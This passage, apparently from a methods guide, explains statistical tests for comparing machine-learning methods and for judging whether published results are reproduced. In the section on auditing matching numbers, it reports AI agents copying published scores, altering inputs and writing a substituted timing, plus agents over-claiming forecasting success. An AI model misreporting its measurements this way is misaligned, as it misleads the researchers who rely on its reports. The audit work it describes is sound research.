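Suppose the team had designed the experiment differently and got the same ten scores. For each run it collected fresh data, split them, and trained both methods on that split, so the luck of the split largely cancels when the team subtracts one score from the other. The differences are 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. Their average is 0.4 and their standard deviation 0.22, so the standard error is 0.22/√5, or 0.10, and

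$$t = \frac{0.4}{0.10} = 4.0$$

With four degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.016 and the 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.68. The difference is now significant on the same scores because A and B tended to do well on the same splits, with a correlation of 0.70.

The pairing has to come from the experimental design. If the team sorted the results of its original, unrelated runs from worst to best for each method and paired them in that order, the p-value would be about 0.0002, purely because sorted lists rise together.

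Pairing also has a small drawback. Five pairs give four degrees of freedom instead of 7.7, so the interval needs a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 2.32. If the methods' scores are unrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the variance of the difference to make up for this. Knopov and Shvai found a worse case when they compared two training algorithms and two kinds of network unit in a public collection of small image classifiers. Runs with the same seed had negatively correlated scores (−0.23 and −0.44), although ten pairs are too few to rule out chance. With those correlations, a new experiment would need 18 and 14 pairs, compared with 14 and 10 runs per method without pairing.

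### Scores from overlapping data

Few teams can collect fresh data for every run, so teams usually split one dataset repeatedly or use cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves once as the test set. The scores from either procedure look independent but are not, so a t-test on them finds false differences too often.

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, uses a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example to explain why scores from the same dataset can rise and fall together. In the example, the dataset has a large cluster of points in one category and a small cluster in another. The researcher splits the data in half, trains on each half and tests on the other, which gives two scores. If the whole small cluster lands in one half, both scores are poor, because the classifier that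 never saw the cluster gets all of it wrong and the other may confuse some points of the large cluster with it. If the small cluster divides evenly, both scores are good. In ten-fold cross-validation the training sets also overlap, and any two share eight of their nine parts.

Dietterich simulated two learning algorithms with the same overall error rate, each better on a different half of the population, and counted how often five tests declared a difference. A paired t-test on a series of random splits, the most popular test at the time, produced the most false differences, and Dietterich concluded that nobody should use it. A paired t-test on ten-fold cross-validation also produced somewhat too many.

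Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, worked out a correction, which follows from the formula for correlated runs. If $k$ scores have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

The scatter among the scores doesn't show the luck they share, so the sample variance $s^2$ estimates only $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. Writing the variance of the average in terms of $s^2$ gives

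$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)$$

An ordinary t-test uses only the $1/k$. Nobody can estimate $\rho$ reliably from the scores themselves, so Nadeau and Bengio approximated it. They assumed that the error on a test example depends on the example and the size of the training set but not on which examples the training set contains. The correlation is then the share of the data held out for testing, and the variance becomes

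$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)$$

If the five paired splits came from one pool of 5,000 images, with 1,000 held out each time, the factor would be 1/5 + 1,000/4,000 = 0.45 instead of 0.20. The standard error would rise from 0.10 to 0.15, $t$ would fall from 4.0 to 2.67, and the p-value would rise from 0.016 to 0.056, so the overlap between splits would cancel nearly all of the benefit of pairing.

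The correction matters most when there are many scores. Ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation give 100 scores, for which the ordinary variance factor is 0.01 and the corrected one 0.121, so the ordinary standard error is about 3.5 times too small. Adding repetitions can't bring the corrected factor below 1/9.

In simulations on small samples of a letter-recognition dataset, Nadeau and Bengio found that the corrected test produced false differences at about the intended rate or slightly below it. Using more than 15 splits barely improved its ability to detect real differences. The correction rests on a rough approximation. Nadeau and Bengio derived it for random splits, but researchers now commonly apply it to cross-validation too.

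Dietterich's own solution was to repeat two-fold cross-validation five times, which trains each method ten times. Within each repetition the two training sets do not overlap. The statistic is

$$\tilde{t} = \frac{d_1}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}s_i^2}}$$

where $d_1$ is the difference between the methods on the very first split and $s_i^2$ is the variance of the two differences in repetition $i$. Dietterich used one difference in the numerator because the average over all the splits was sometimes badly wrong. The test has five degrees of freedom and rarely finds false differences, but each method trains on only half of the data, and Nadeau and Bengio found the test less able to detect real differences than theirs.

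### Comparing two single trained models

If each method can run only once, Dietterich recommends *McNemar's test*, the only one of the five that rarely found false differences in that case. It uses only the test items on which the two trained models disagree. Let $n_A$ be the number that only A's model gets right and $n_B$ the number that only B's model gets right. If

$$\frac{(|n_A - n_B| - 1)^2}{n_A + n_B}$$

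is greater than 3.84, the difference is significant at the 5% level. Suppose one model from A labels 912 images correctly and one from B labels 916, and they disagree on 40 images, of which A's model gets 18 right and B's gets 22. The statistic is 9/40, or 0.23. With 40 disagreements, B's model would have to be 14 images ahead, or 1.4 points, before the difference became significant.

McNemar's test compares two trained models. It does not measure how much results vary between training runs, so it can support a claim about the methods only if that variation is small. Knopov and Shvai's intervals from resampled images also left out this variation, and they contained the true difference between methods only about 53% of the time.

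The test suits leaderboards, where each entry is a finished system. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied an exact version to published results on SWE-bench Verified, the 500 software repairs on which Bjarnason and colleagues measured agents. The two leading entries each solved 396 tasks. The top ten entries all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so their results differed on only the other 164. Among the top thirty entries, none of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. On a larger set of tasks from the same benchmark, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs did. The order of neighbours on the smaller leaderboard is therefore weak evidence about which agent is better.

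### How many runs to plan

Five runs per method were too few to tell whether A and B differ, and the team could have known this beforehand. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Researchers often aim for a power of 80%.

The required number of runs follows from two conditions. The measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. Chance will put the measured difference more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one 20% of the time. The true difference $\Delta$ must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors. With $n$ runs per method and a standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs, the standard error is $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/n}$, so

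$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The average of the two variances is 0.08. To detect a difference of 0.4, the team needs 2 × 0.08 × 7.84/0.16, or about eight runs per method. This formula treats the standard deviation as known, and allowing for its uncertainty raises the number of runs to about nine. With only five runs per method, the team would have detected a true difference of 0.4 about half the time.

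Small experiments also exaggerate the differences they detect. With five runs per method and this much scatter, only a measured difference above about 0.41 is significant. If B were 0.2 better, every significant result in its favour would show at least twice its true lead.

Because $\Delta$ is squared, halving the difference to be detected takes four times as many runs, so a true difference of 0.2 would take about 32 runs per method. Bjarnason and colleagues published the same calculation for their agents on SWE-bench Verified, using the smallest, median and largest standard deviations they had measured:

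| Difference to detect | Standard deviation 0.7 points | Standard deviation 1.5 points | Standard deviation 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |

Reinforcement learning can be much noisier. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, puts the standard deviation between seeds at about five points. With that much variation, detecting a five-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a three-point gain takes 44, and a two-point gain takes 99, which is more than almost anyone runs.

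The usual objection to repeated runs is that nobody can afford them. Bjarnason and colleagues agree that the cost is a problem, especially for university groups like their own, but argue that decisions based on noise cost more in the long run. Whether that is true depends on the price of a run. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that ranking the agents in their flight-delay experiment would take 39 to 113 runs of each. In one comparison of agents using the same model, a run cost about $0.08 with one agent and $1.86 with another. At those prices, 113 runs cost about $9 or $210, which is cheap for a published claim. When a training run takes months and a team has only one, it has to keep to the narrower claims that a single run allows.

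The team should choose $\Delta$ as the smallest difference that would matter to it, not the measured 0.4, which is affected by chance in the first five runs. It should also fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs and retesting until the p-value falls below 0.05 raises the probability of getting a significant result by chance.

### Significant differences that don't matter

With enough runs, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Benavoli and colleagues argue that no two classifiers are ever exactly equally accurate, so the result of testing for exact equality depends mostly on how much data the researcher collected. They compared two simple classifiers on 54 datasets, using ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation and the corrected t-test. On a hepatitis dataset, the p-value was 0.077 with 15 of the 100 scores and 0.048 with all of them. The estimated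 difference was less than one percentage point, which is too small to matter for most purposes.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found a difference that was highly significant but of limited use for predicting single runs. Agents using a larger language model produced programs that scored 0.0091 AUC higher on average than those from agents using a smaller model in the same family. With about 150 runs per model, the gain was 7.1 standard errors from zero. In a single run of each, however, the smaller model would score higher 28% of the time.

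Bouthillier and colleagues build this kind of figure into their decision rule. They ask how often a run of the new method would beat a run of the old one, and propose that this probability should reach 0.75 before anyone calls the new method better. If scores follow bell curves with equal spread and the runs are unpaired, 0.75 corresponds to a gap of about one standard deviation between runs. The procedure has four steps:

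1. Run both methods many times, in pairs where possible, varying as many sources of randomness as the budget allows.
2. Count the share of pairs in which the new method wins.
3. Resample the pairs with the bootstrap to get a confidence interval for this share.
4. Conclude that the new method is better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75.

The last step is more lenient than the rule's name suggests, because the interval only has to lie above 0.5 and extend to at least 0.75. An interval from 0.55 to 0.78 passes, although the true probability could well be 0.6.

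Bouthillier and colleagues compared three decision rules in simulations that used the means and variances from their five tasks and varied how much better one method really was. Two of the rules counted one method as better if the scores differed by more than about two standard deviations, a threshold that matched the average published improvement. One of these rules compared single runs, and the other compared averages of 50 runs.

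| Rule | Finds a false improvement | Misses a real improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between single runs | about 10% | about 75% |
| Gap between averages of 50 runs | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of winning, 50 runs | about 5% | about 30% |

A "real improvement" here means a true probability of winning of at least 0.75. Comparing averages did poorly mostly because of the threshold. An average of 50 runs is close to the true mean, so a rule that requires a gap of two standard deviations misses nearly every improvement of one standard deviation. Bouthillier and colleagues make the same point and note that a t-test would adjust the threshold to the variance and the number of runs. The simulation is therefore strong evidence against fixed thresholds and single runs, but weaker evidence against t-tests. The probability rule still worked reasonably well when all 50 runs shared one hyperparameter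 search.

The rule needs more runs than the team has. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend 29 runs per method to keep both kinds of error at 5%, and detecting a probability of 0.55 would take more than 700. In the paired version of the example, B won all five times, so the bootstrap can draw only wins and the interval shrinks to a single point at 1.0. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend this kind of interval only for values below 0.95.

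### Many comparisons and exploratory work

A 5% chance of a false finding applies to one comparison. If a team compares its baseline with 20 equally good variants in independent experiments, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the cutoff by the number of comparisons, so each p-value would have to be below 0.0025. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest raising the 0.75 threshold in a similar way, but warn that the correction becomes too strict for competitions with hundreds of entries. In such competitions the choice of winner is partly arbitrary, and they recommend highlighting every method that can't be distinguished from the best.

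Choices that nobody counts as comparisons have the same effect. If a researcher measures accuracy, training time and calibration, then builds the paper around whichever favours the new method, they have made three comparisons and reported one. Krishnamachari advises students to write down the hypothesis, one main measure of success and the test conditions before running anything, and to report every condition, including those where the new method doesn't help.

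This advice doesn't fit exploratory work, in which researchers try dozens of ideas once each and follow up the promising ones. Running every idea eight times would use up the budget on bad ideas, and researchers can't write down a hypothesis before the experiments suggest it. The scores from such a search also can't serve as evidence that the winner is better. If 20 equally good variants get one run each, the best score will typically be about 1.9 standard deviations above the true average, or 0.56 points if the standard deviation is 0.3. The team can choose the winner however it likes, but it should then stop changing it and compare it with the baseline in new runs with new seeds.

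Some teams need a good program but don't need to rank methods. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that keeping the best of three attempts, judged on separate evaluation data after discarding attempts that broke the rules, gave a median AUC 0.0081 higher than a single attempt. Three attempts were enough for that gain but far too few to show which agent was better.

### Showing that two methods perform equally

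A non-significant difference doesn't show that two methods perform equally, though papers often cite one to claim that a method needing less compute performs "on par" with one needing more. A test on two noisy runs per method will rarely detect a difference even if one exists. The p-value also isn't the probability that the methods are equal. On one of Benavoli and colleagues' datasets it was 0.622, which doesn't mean there was a 62% probability that the classifiers were equal.

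To show equality, a researcher has to reverse the burden of proof. The method, which comes from trials of generic drugs, starts with a *margin* $\delta$, the largest difference that the researcher will treat as unimportant. The hypothesis to reject is now that the methods differ by at least $\delta$. *Two one-sided tests* do this, one for each direction:

$$T_- = \frac{\hat{\Delta} + \delta}{\text{SE}} \qquad\qquad T_+ = \frac{\hat{\Delta} - \delta}{\text{SE}}$$

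Here $\hat{\Delta}$ is the measured difference and SE its standard error. If $T_-$ is large enough, B is not worse than A by $\delta$ or more. If $T_+$ is far enough below zero, B is not better by $\delta$ or more. The researcher needs both results, each at the 5% level, which is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

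Suppose the team fixed a margin of 0.5 points before training. To show that A and B are equal within that margin, $T_-$ must be above 1.87 and $T_+$ below −1.87. In the original, unpaired design, $T_-$ is 5.03 but $T_+$ is only −0.56. The 90% interval for the difference runs from 0.07 to 0.73, beyond the margin, as does the paired interval of 0.19 to 0.61. With the unpaired design, the team has shown neither that A and B differ, by the usual 95% standard, nor that they are equal within half a point. It could have claimed equality with a margin of one point, which is why it must choose the margin before seeing the scores.

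#### Knopov and Shvai's case study

Knopov and Shvai developed these tests for repeated training runs after one of them had compared two ways of training an image model that also has to detect unfamiliar images. Over two runs of each, the average AUROC scores (another name for AUC, where 1 is perfect) were 0.7022 and 0.7079. The difference was inside the margin of 0.01, but its 90% interval, from −0.032 to 0.043, extended past the margin in both directions, so the study could not claim that the methods were equal.

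A simulation with the same variance showed that the experiment had almost no chance of success. Even if the two methods were exactly equal, two runs of each would have certified equality about 3% of the time. For 80% power, the required number of runs is

$$n \geq \frac{2\sigma^2(1.645 + 1.28)^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is again the standard deviation between runs. With a small-sample adjustment, this gives 12 runs per method for a margin of 0.01, and 45 for a margin of 0.005.

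These figures assume that the methods are exactly equal, the case that requires the fewest runs. If the true difference were the measured 0.0056, the study would need about 42 runs per method. To compare A and B with a margin of 0.5 points, the team would need about seven runs per method if the two were equal, but about 100 if B were 0.4 points better, because the true difference would then be only 0.1 points below the margin.

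The figure of 12 is very uncertain because the variance came from two runs of each method. Knopov and Shvai calculate that the right number could be anywhere from four to several thousand. They also chose the margin when they analysed the original data, so they present the study as an illustration.

One recommendation is to estimate the variance from a pilot of four to six runs per method before planning the main experiment. In a test on 1,000 networks that differed only in their seeds, pilots of five runs per method led to experiments that certified equality in 60–66% of cases instead of the intended 80%, because a small pilot often underestimates the variance and misses the occasional very bad run. Planning with a cautiously high estimate of the variance raised the figure to 78–80% but required about 50% more runs.

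Some benchmarks are too noisy to show that two methods perform equally in a realistic number of runs. On RTE, the sentence task with 277 test items, 25 versions of BERT had a standard deviation of 6.1 points, and showing equality within one point would take 636 runs per method. On a similar task with 9,815 items, the standard deviation was 0.2 points. Knopov and Shvai compared two learning rates on it and found one 0.4 points better, with a 90% interval from 0.28 to 0.52. The whole interval is above zero and below the one-point margin, so the difference was statistically significant even though the two rates were equal for practical purposes.

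Knopov and Shvai also warn about methods that occasionally fail outright. Five runs will often contain no failure, so two methods can pass the tests for equality even if one of them fails once in 20 runs. They advise looking at every score and treating the failure rate as a separate result.

#### The region of practical equivalence

Benavoli and colleagues want researchers to abandon significance tests and calculate probabilities for the difference itself. In this *Bayesian* approach, the researcher starts with a *prior*, a distribution describing which differences are plausible before the experiment, and updates it with the data. The margin becomes a *region of practical equivalence*, and the researcher calculates the probabilities that the true difference lies below, inside or above it. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) sets the region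 at one percentage point of accuracy on either side of zero, and acknowledges that no choice of limits is uniquely correct.

With a prior that favours no particular difference, the probability that B is better than A is roughly 97%. If methods within half a point of each other count as practically equivalent, the probability that A and B are equivalent is about 70%, and the probability that B is better by more than half a point is about 30%. These probabilities are a more direct answer to the team's question than a p-value of 0.057. A team that wanted 95% certainty before claiming equivalence would still have to call the result undecided, as it did with the two one-sided tests.

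The Bayesian result depends on the prior, especially when there are few runs. The two one-sided tests limit how often researchers falsely claim equality, to about 5% if the assumptions hold. Knopov and Shvai add that the Bayesian work on classifiers gives no formula for the number of runs, so a team that prefers the Bayesian approach has to find that number by simulation.

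## Judging whether a published result has been reproduced

Suppose a paper reports an average score of 91.2% for method A. A second team trains the method once, using the same code and data but a new seed, and gets 90.5%. Both scores depend partly on chance, so a fair rule for comparing them has to allow for the variation in each.

### The 2.8-standard-deviation rule

In the simplest case, each team has a single score. If single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two independent runs has a variance of $2\sigma^2$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. For a bell curve, 95% of such differences are smaller than $1.96 \times \sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or $2.77\sigma$. ISO rounds this to 2.8, because it wants a rule of thumb that people who are not statisticians can apply:

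$$|Y_1 - Y_2| \leq 2.8\,\sigma$$

For method A, with a standard deviation of 0.31 points, two single runs should differ by no more than about 0.9 points. A score of 91.2% therefore agrees with both 90.8% and 90.5%. The rule comes from a 1994 ISO standard, which ISO confirmed as current in 2022.

The right value of $\sigma$ depends on who repeats the experiment. If the same team repeats it, $\sigma$ is the repeatability standard deviation. If a different team does, $\sigma$ is the larger reproducibility standard deviation. If these are 0.3 and 0.5 points, two runs by the same team may differ by up to 0.84 points and two runs by different teams by up to 1.4. A second team that applies the smaller limit will report too many failures.

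Running the experiment more often reduces only part of this allowance. If the two teams average $n_1$ and $n_2$ runs, ISO's limit for the difference between the averages is

$$\sqrt{(2.8\,\sigma_R)^2 - (2.8\,\sigma_r)^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{2n_1} - \frac{1}{2n_2}\right)}$$

If each laboratory averages five runs, the limit falls from 1.4 points to 1.18. With unlimited runs it would still be 1.12, because more runs don't reduce the variation between laboratories.

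When two results differ by more than the limit, ISO treats both as suspect and calls for an investigation, whereas readers of machine-learning papers usually doubt only the newer one. If measurements are inexpensive and both results come from one laboratory, ISO advises the laboratory to take two more measurements. It then reports the average of all four if they are close enough together, and the median otherwise. ISO notes that abandoning the data may sometimes be better.

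These limits assume that somebody has measured $\sigma$ in a large experiment. In machine learning, the only estimate is often the scatter of a few runs in the original paper.

### The prediction interval

Suppose the original paper gives the average $\bar{Y}$ and standard deviation $s$ of $n$ runs, and the second team has one new run. The average has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$ and the new run has a variance of $\sigma^2$, so their difference has a variance of $\sigma^2(1 + 1/n)$. Replacing $\sigma$ with its estimate $s$, and 1.96 with the multiplier from the t-distribution, gives the prediction interval:

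$$\bar{Y} \pm t_{n-1}\,s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

For method A, the 95% prediction interval for a single new run is 91.2 ± 2.78 × 0.31 × √1.2, or 90.3 to 92.1. The second team's 90.5% falls inside this interval, so it agrees with the published result. It falls outside the 95% confidence interval of 90.8 to 91.6, but that interval is for the method's average. A 95% confidence interval from five runs contains the next single run only about two times in three.

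More reference runs make the two intervals increasingly different. With a standard deviation of 0.31:

| Reference runs | Confidence interval (average ±) | Prediction interval (average ±) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.77 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.64 |

If the second team trains $m$ times and compares averages, the 1 under the square root becomes $1/m$. With five new runs, their average agrees with the paper if it falls between 90.7% and 91.7%. A single run of 90.5% agrees with the paper, but a five-run average of 90.5% does not. Repeating the experiment several times is therefore more informative than repeating it once.

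A wide prediction interval makes agreement easy. All five of method B's scores, from 91.3 to 91.9, fall inside method A's interval, so if the second team trained method B by mistake, any of those runs would count as a reproduction of method A. A paper with only three runs has a wider interval, so its result is even easier to agree with. The verdict "reproduced" therefore means little unless the team also states the width of the interval.

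The interval also assumes that both teams test on the same 1,000 images. A team with its own test images has to allow for test-set noise of about 0.9 points in each set.

### *ReproBridge* and 1,463 published numbers

Many papers report one score and no standard deviation, so nobody can calculate a prediction interval from them. The second team can do it the other way round: run the experiment several times, calculate an interval from its own scores, and see whether the published one falls inside. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and Google did this on a large scale for *ReproBridge*, published in November 2026:

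1. They started with the 742 "spotlight" papers of ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and kept the 241 that had code and were not purely theoretical.
2. They drew 50 of these at random and dropped 14. Six lacked code or other files, four needed too much computing, and four relied on closed models. This left 36.
3. From the main tables they selected 1,463 numbers that describe each paper's own method.
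4. Five people were to repeat every experiment on separate servers, starting from the same version of the code. They could use coding agents but had to inspect the scripts themselves. They had to settle any unspecified seeds before seeing a score, and they could not rerun a valid experiment because its score disagreed with the paper.
5. From the five results, with average $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the researchers calculated the range

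$$\bar{x} \pm \max\left(2.78\,s\,\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5}},\; 0.01\,|\bar{x}|\right)$$

The first term is the 95% prediction interval. The second sets a minimum width of 1% of the average. If a paper reports an average over five seeds, each person's result is also an average over five seeds, so the results are comparable.

| Outcome | Numbers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published score inside the range, results stable | 701 | 47.9% |
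| Published score inside the range, results variable | 328 | 22.4% |
| Experiment ran, published score outside the range | 183 | 12.5% |
| Missing files, broken dependencies or faulty code | 186 | 12.7% |
| Not enough computing power or no access | 65 | 4.4% |

"Variable" means that the five results spanned more than 10% of the published score. Of all the published numbers, 70.3% agreed with the repetitions. Of the 1,212 that people could check, 85% agreed. If every published score came from a faithful run, about 5% of those 1,212, or roughly 60, would still fall outside a 95% interval by chance. The researchers found 183, so chance probably explains only a minority of the mismatches. This estimate is rough because many numbers come from the same experiment.

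#### What the sample leaves out

The 70.3% describes only the results the researchers tried to reproduce, and they acknowledge that it is not a rate for machine learning or even for the conference. The sample contains highly rated papers with public code, and 14 of the 50 papers dropped out before anyone tried to reproduce a number. Most of the largest experiments are missing because the researchers excluded papers if more than half of their main experiments needed over 100 hours on a top-end GPU or more than one eight-GPU machine. They also left out the scores of rival methods. If a paper's authors tuned a rival badly, their own method's score could still agree perfectly even though the comparison was misleading.

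#### What the 1% floor does

Some experiments, such as testing a saved model, give the same number every time. The standard deviation and the width of the prediction interval are then both zero, so a published score would fail because of a rounding difference alone. The floor prevents this, and it set the range for 197 of the 1,029 numbers that agreed.

For these stable experiments, a 1% floor can be loose. A saved classifier that labels 912 of 1,000 images correctly should label the same 912 correctly next time, yet the floor would allow a difference of nine images, more than twice the gap between methods A and B.

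The floor also depends on how a paper expresses its result. It allows 0.91 percentage points on either side of an accuracy of 91.2%, but only 0.09 points if the paper reports the same result as an error rate of 8.8%. A fixed tolerance in the units of the score, with a stated reason, would avoid this.

#### Coding agents with prepared packages

The researchers next gave the 1,029 matching numbers to four AI models working as agents, three of Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each agent had 24 hours per paper and started from either the paper's released code or a package that one of the models, Claude Opus 5, had prepared without seeing the human results. The package contained repaired code, installation scripts, launch scripts, and a guide that recorded every unclear setting and how the agent resolved it.

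The agents' average success rate rose from 76.4% with the released code to 92.6% with the packages. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained most, from 67.6% to 90.8%, and Opus 5 gained least, from 89.2% to 94.7%. In a separate test on 12 papers, removing any one part of the package lowered the success rate by 3.1 to 5.2 points. A package cost about $140 in model fees to build, and the savings would cover this after 8 to 13 rounds of reuse.

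People had already reproduced all 1,029 numbers, so the 92.6% figure is weak evidence of how many published results are sound. It does show that incomplete instructions cause many failed repetitions. In one evaluation, the packages turned 813 failures into successes but also turned 136 successes into failures, sometimes because the package preserved a wrong setting.

The success rate also depends on the choice of interval. When the researchers used a narrower 80% prediction interval, Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate with the released code fell from 67.6% to 47.7%.

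#### Why a matching number needs an audit

A number inside the interval doesn't prove that anyone ran the specified experiment. The agents could read the published score in the paper, so they could aim for it, and even an honest mistake can land close by. The researchers therefore had a separate AI agent trace each matching number back to the code and output files that produced it. The auditor could reject a number if the first agent had:

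- copied it without measuring anything
- used a different measuring instrument
- altered a value that goes into the formula
- chosen what to report after seeing the values
- calculated the wrong statistic

One agent had to measure how long one pass through the training data takes. It timed part of the work, extrapolated to the full dataset, and wrote 206 seconds in its files instead of the 32.5 seconds it had recorded. Either time would have passed the comparison with the published score, so the comparison could not reveal the substitution.

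In one evaluation, the auditor rejected 173 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 869 matching numbers when the model worked from the released code, and 6 of 938 when it worked from the packages. Without an audit, the model's success rate on the released code would have looked 17 percentage points higher. Two people checked 818 results by hand and found 39 invalid ones. The main auditor had caught 31 of these, but had also rejected four valid results.

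### Measuring the degree of agreement

An interval still produces a yes or a no. Belz prefers to report how closely results agree, with a coefficient of variation adjusted for small samples:

$$CV^* = \left(1 + \frac{1}{4n}\right)\frac{s^*}{\bar{Y}} \times 100$$

Here $n$ is the number of scores, $\bar{Y}$ is their average, and $s^*$ is the standard deviation, corrected for its tendency to be too small in small samples. For the eight scores of the essay-grading program, the average is 0.7036 and $s^*$ is 0.0261. Dividing gives 3.70%, and multiplying by 1 + 1/32 gives 3.82. For two scores, the formula gives almost exactly the gap between them as a percentage of their average, such as 0.44 for scores of 91.2 and 90.8.

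A yes-or-no verdict hides how far a repeated score is from the original. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz et al., 2021) collected 513 pairs of original and repeated scores from studies that had tried to keep all conditions the same. Only 77 pairs matched exactly. Of the other 436 repeated scores, about two fifths were within 1% of the original and about a quarter were more than 5% away, so calling them all "not reproduced" would treat a difference in the third decimal place the same as a very large one.

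The verdicts also depend on who gives them. Four teams repeated the essay-grading experiment and found similarly large deviations from the published scores, but only one of them concluded that the reproduction had failed.

Belz's coefficient shares a problem with the 1% floor, because both depend on where the scale starts. Two groups of people rated the clarity of computer-written football reports from 1 to 7, and the coefficient for their average ratings was 10.98. It rose to 13.19 when Belz shifted the scale to run from 0 to 6. If the team with the classifier reported error rates of 8.8% and 9.2% instead of accuracies, its coefficient would rise from 0.44 to 4.4.

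The coefficient is also hard to interpret without a list of what changed between measurements. Belz shows this with an ancient neck ring in the British Museum. Seven weighings over about 30 years ranged from 87.2 to 92 grams and gave a coefficient of 2.61, but conservators cleaned off dirt and corrosion between the earliest and the later weighings. Four recent weighings on two sets of scales gave 0.52, and repeated weighings on the same scales gave 0.11 or zero. Belz advises measuring the scatter with every condition fixed, then with chosen conditions changed, and comparing the two.

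This comparison is needed to decide whether a result has been reproduced. A coefficient of 0.44 is ordinary for two runs of method A with different seeds, but it would indicate a fault if both teams had tested the same saved model. A careful report would give both the coefficient, which describes the size of a gap, and a prediction interval, which shows whether random variation could have produced it.

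### How artifact committees set tolerances

Many computer-science conferences have a committee that runs the code behind accepted papers and awards badges. The ACM's badge definitions require results to agree within a stated precision but don't specify what that precision should be, and conferences that build on these definitions are not much more specific.

ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, requires independent results to match the paper's "to a tolerance deemed acceptable for experiments of the given type". Any differences must leave the paper's main claims unchanged. *Badges*, the rules of the IEEE S&P computer-security conference, asks for results "within an allowed tolerance" that support the main claims. Neither text gives a number or formula for the tolerance, or requires fixing it before running the code. In practice, committee members decide case by case what is close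 enough.

Some looseness is reasonable because one committee may have to judge both a proof checker, which should give identical answers every time, and a speed benchmark, whose results depend on the machine. But authors know their own experiment better than a reviewer with a few days to run it, and they could submit a prediction interval along with their code. Without one, a reader who sees the badge can't tell whether the committee accepted a gap of 0.1 points or 5 points.

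IEEE S&P accepts scaled-down versions of long experiments if the authors explain convincingly why they are meaningful. A classifier trained on a tenth of the images has a different true average score, so no interval around the published score applies to it. Such a run can support a claim about which method is better or how a score changes, but not the score itself. ETAPS urges its committees to be careful with the "Results Reproduced" badge because it requires a subsequent study by other people, which a short evaluation may not be able to provide.

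### When numbers agree but conclusions don't

Both badge rules mention the main claims as well as the numbers, and a second team can match the numbers without reproducing the main claim. Suppose the team trains methods A and B once each and gets 91.5% and 91.3%. Method B's prediction interval is 90.8 to 92.4, so both scores agree with the published ones. But the paper found B ahead by 0.4 points, and now A is ahead. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so even if B really is 0.4 points better, A will score higher about 16% of the time. To test the ranking, the second team needs about nine runs per method, according to the earlier power calculation.

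A rerun can also produce different scores but the same ranking. Lorandi and Belz (2024), in *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, used the original authors' code and trained models to rerun programs that write text with a chosen topic, sentiment or level of politeness. One program's share of non-toxic texts came out at 96.9% instead of 90.7%, a coefficient of variation of 6.59. Yet the programs ranked in the same order as in the original papers in all 13 comparisons in one experiment and all 18 in another.

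Lorandi and Belz count each pairwise ranking as one finding and report the share of findings that the repetition confirms. They report this separately from the coefficient for single scores and the correlation between whole sets of scores. They repeated only the original authors' own programs and none of the rival methods, so even a perfect share does not show that the new programs beat older ones.

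A conclusion can be wrong even when a reproduction matches the published scores and rankings. Belz and colleagues describe a team that rebuilt six entries to a competition in understanding arguments. One score was identical, the others were within 0.036, and the ranking was the same. But the competition's data contained unintended clues, and the scores fell sharply when the team ran the programs on a corrected version. The published scores were repeatable but did not measure what the competition was meant to measure.

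Conclusions also depend on how much evidence a team requires. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four AI agents simulated monthly returns on an asset and asked whether they could forecast the returns better than the historical average. On 110 datasets with nothing to predict, the agents reported success in 16–44% of cases, compared with 8% for a conventional statistical test. Liu then told three of the agents to report success only at a 5% significance level, after accounting for everything they had tried. Their false claims fell to 0–3%, but they also missed more real signals, and one agent's detection rate dropped from 59% to 6%.

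A single sentence about earlier research also changed how often Claude Opus 5.5 reported success. It did so in 32% of one group of datasets after reading that forecasting was unlikely to work, and in 61% after reading that earlier studies had found a genuine signal. Two teams could therefore get identical numbers and publish opposite conclusions. A team repeating an experiment should use the original decision rule or announce its own before seeing the scores.

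### Diagnosing a failed repetition

If the second team's score falls outside the prediction interval, the cause may be random variation, a systematic shift, a missing detail, or a lucky run in the original work. Each cause calls for a different next step.

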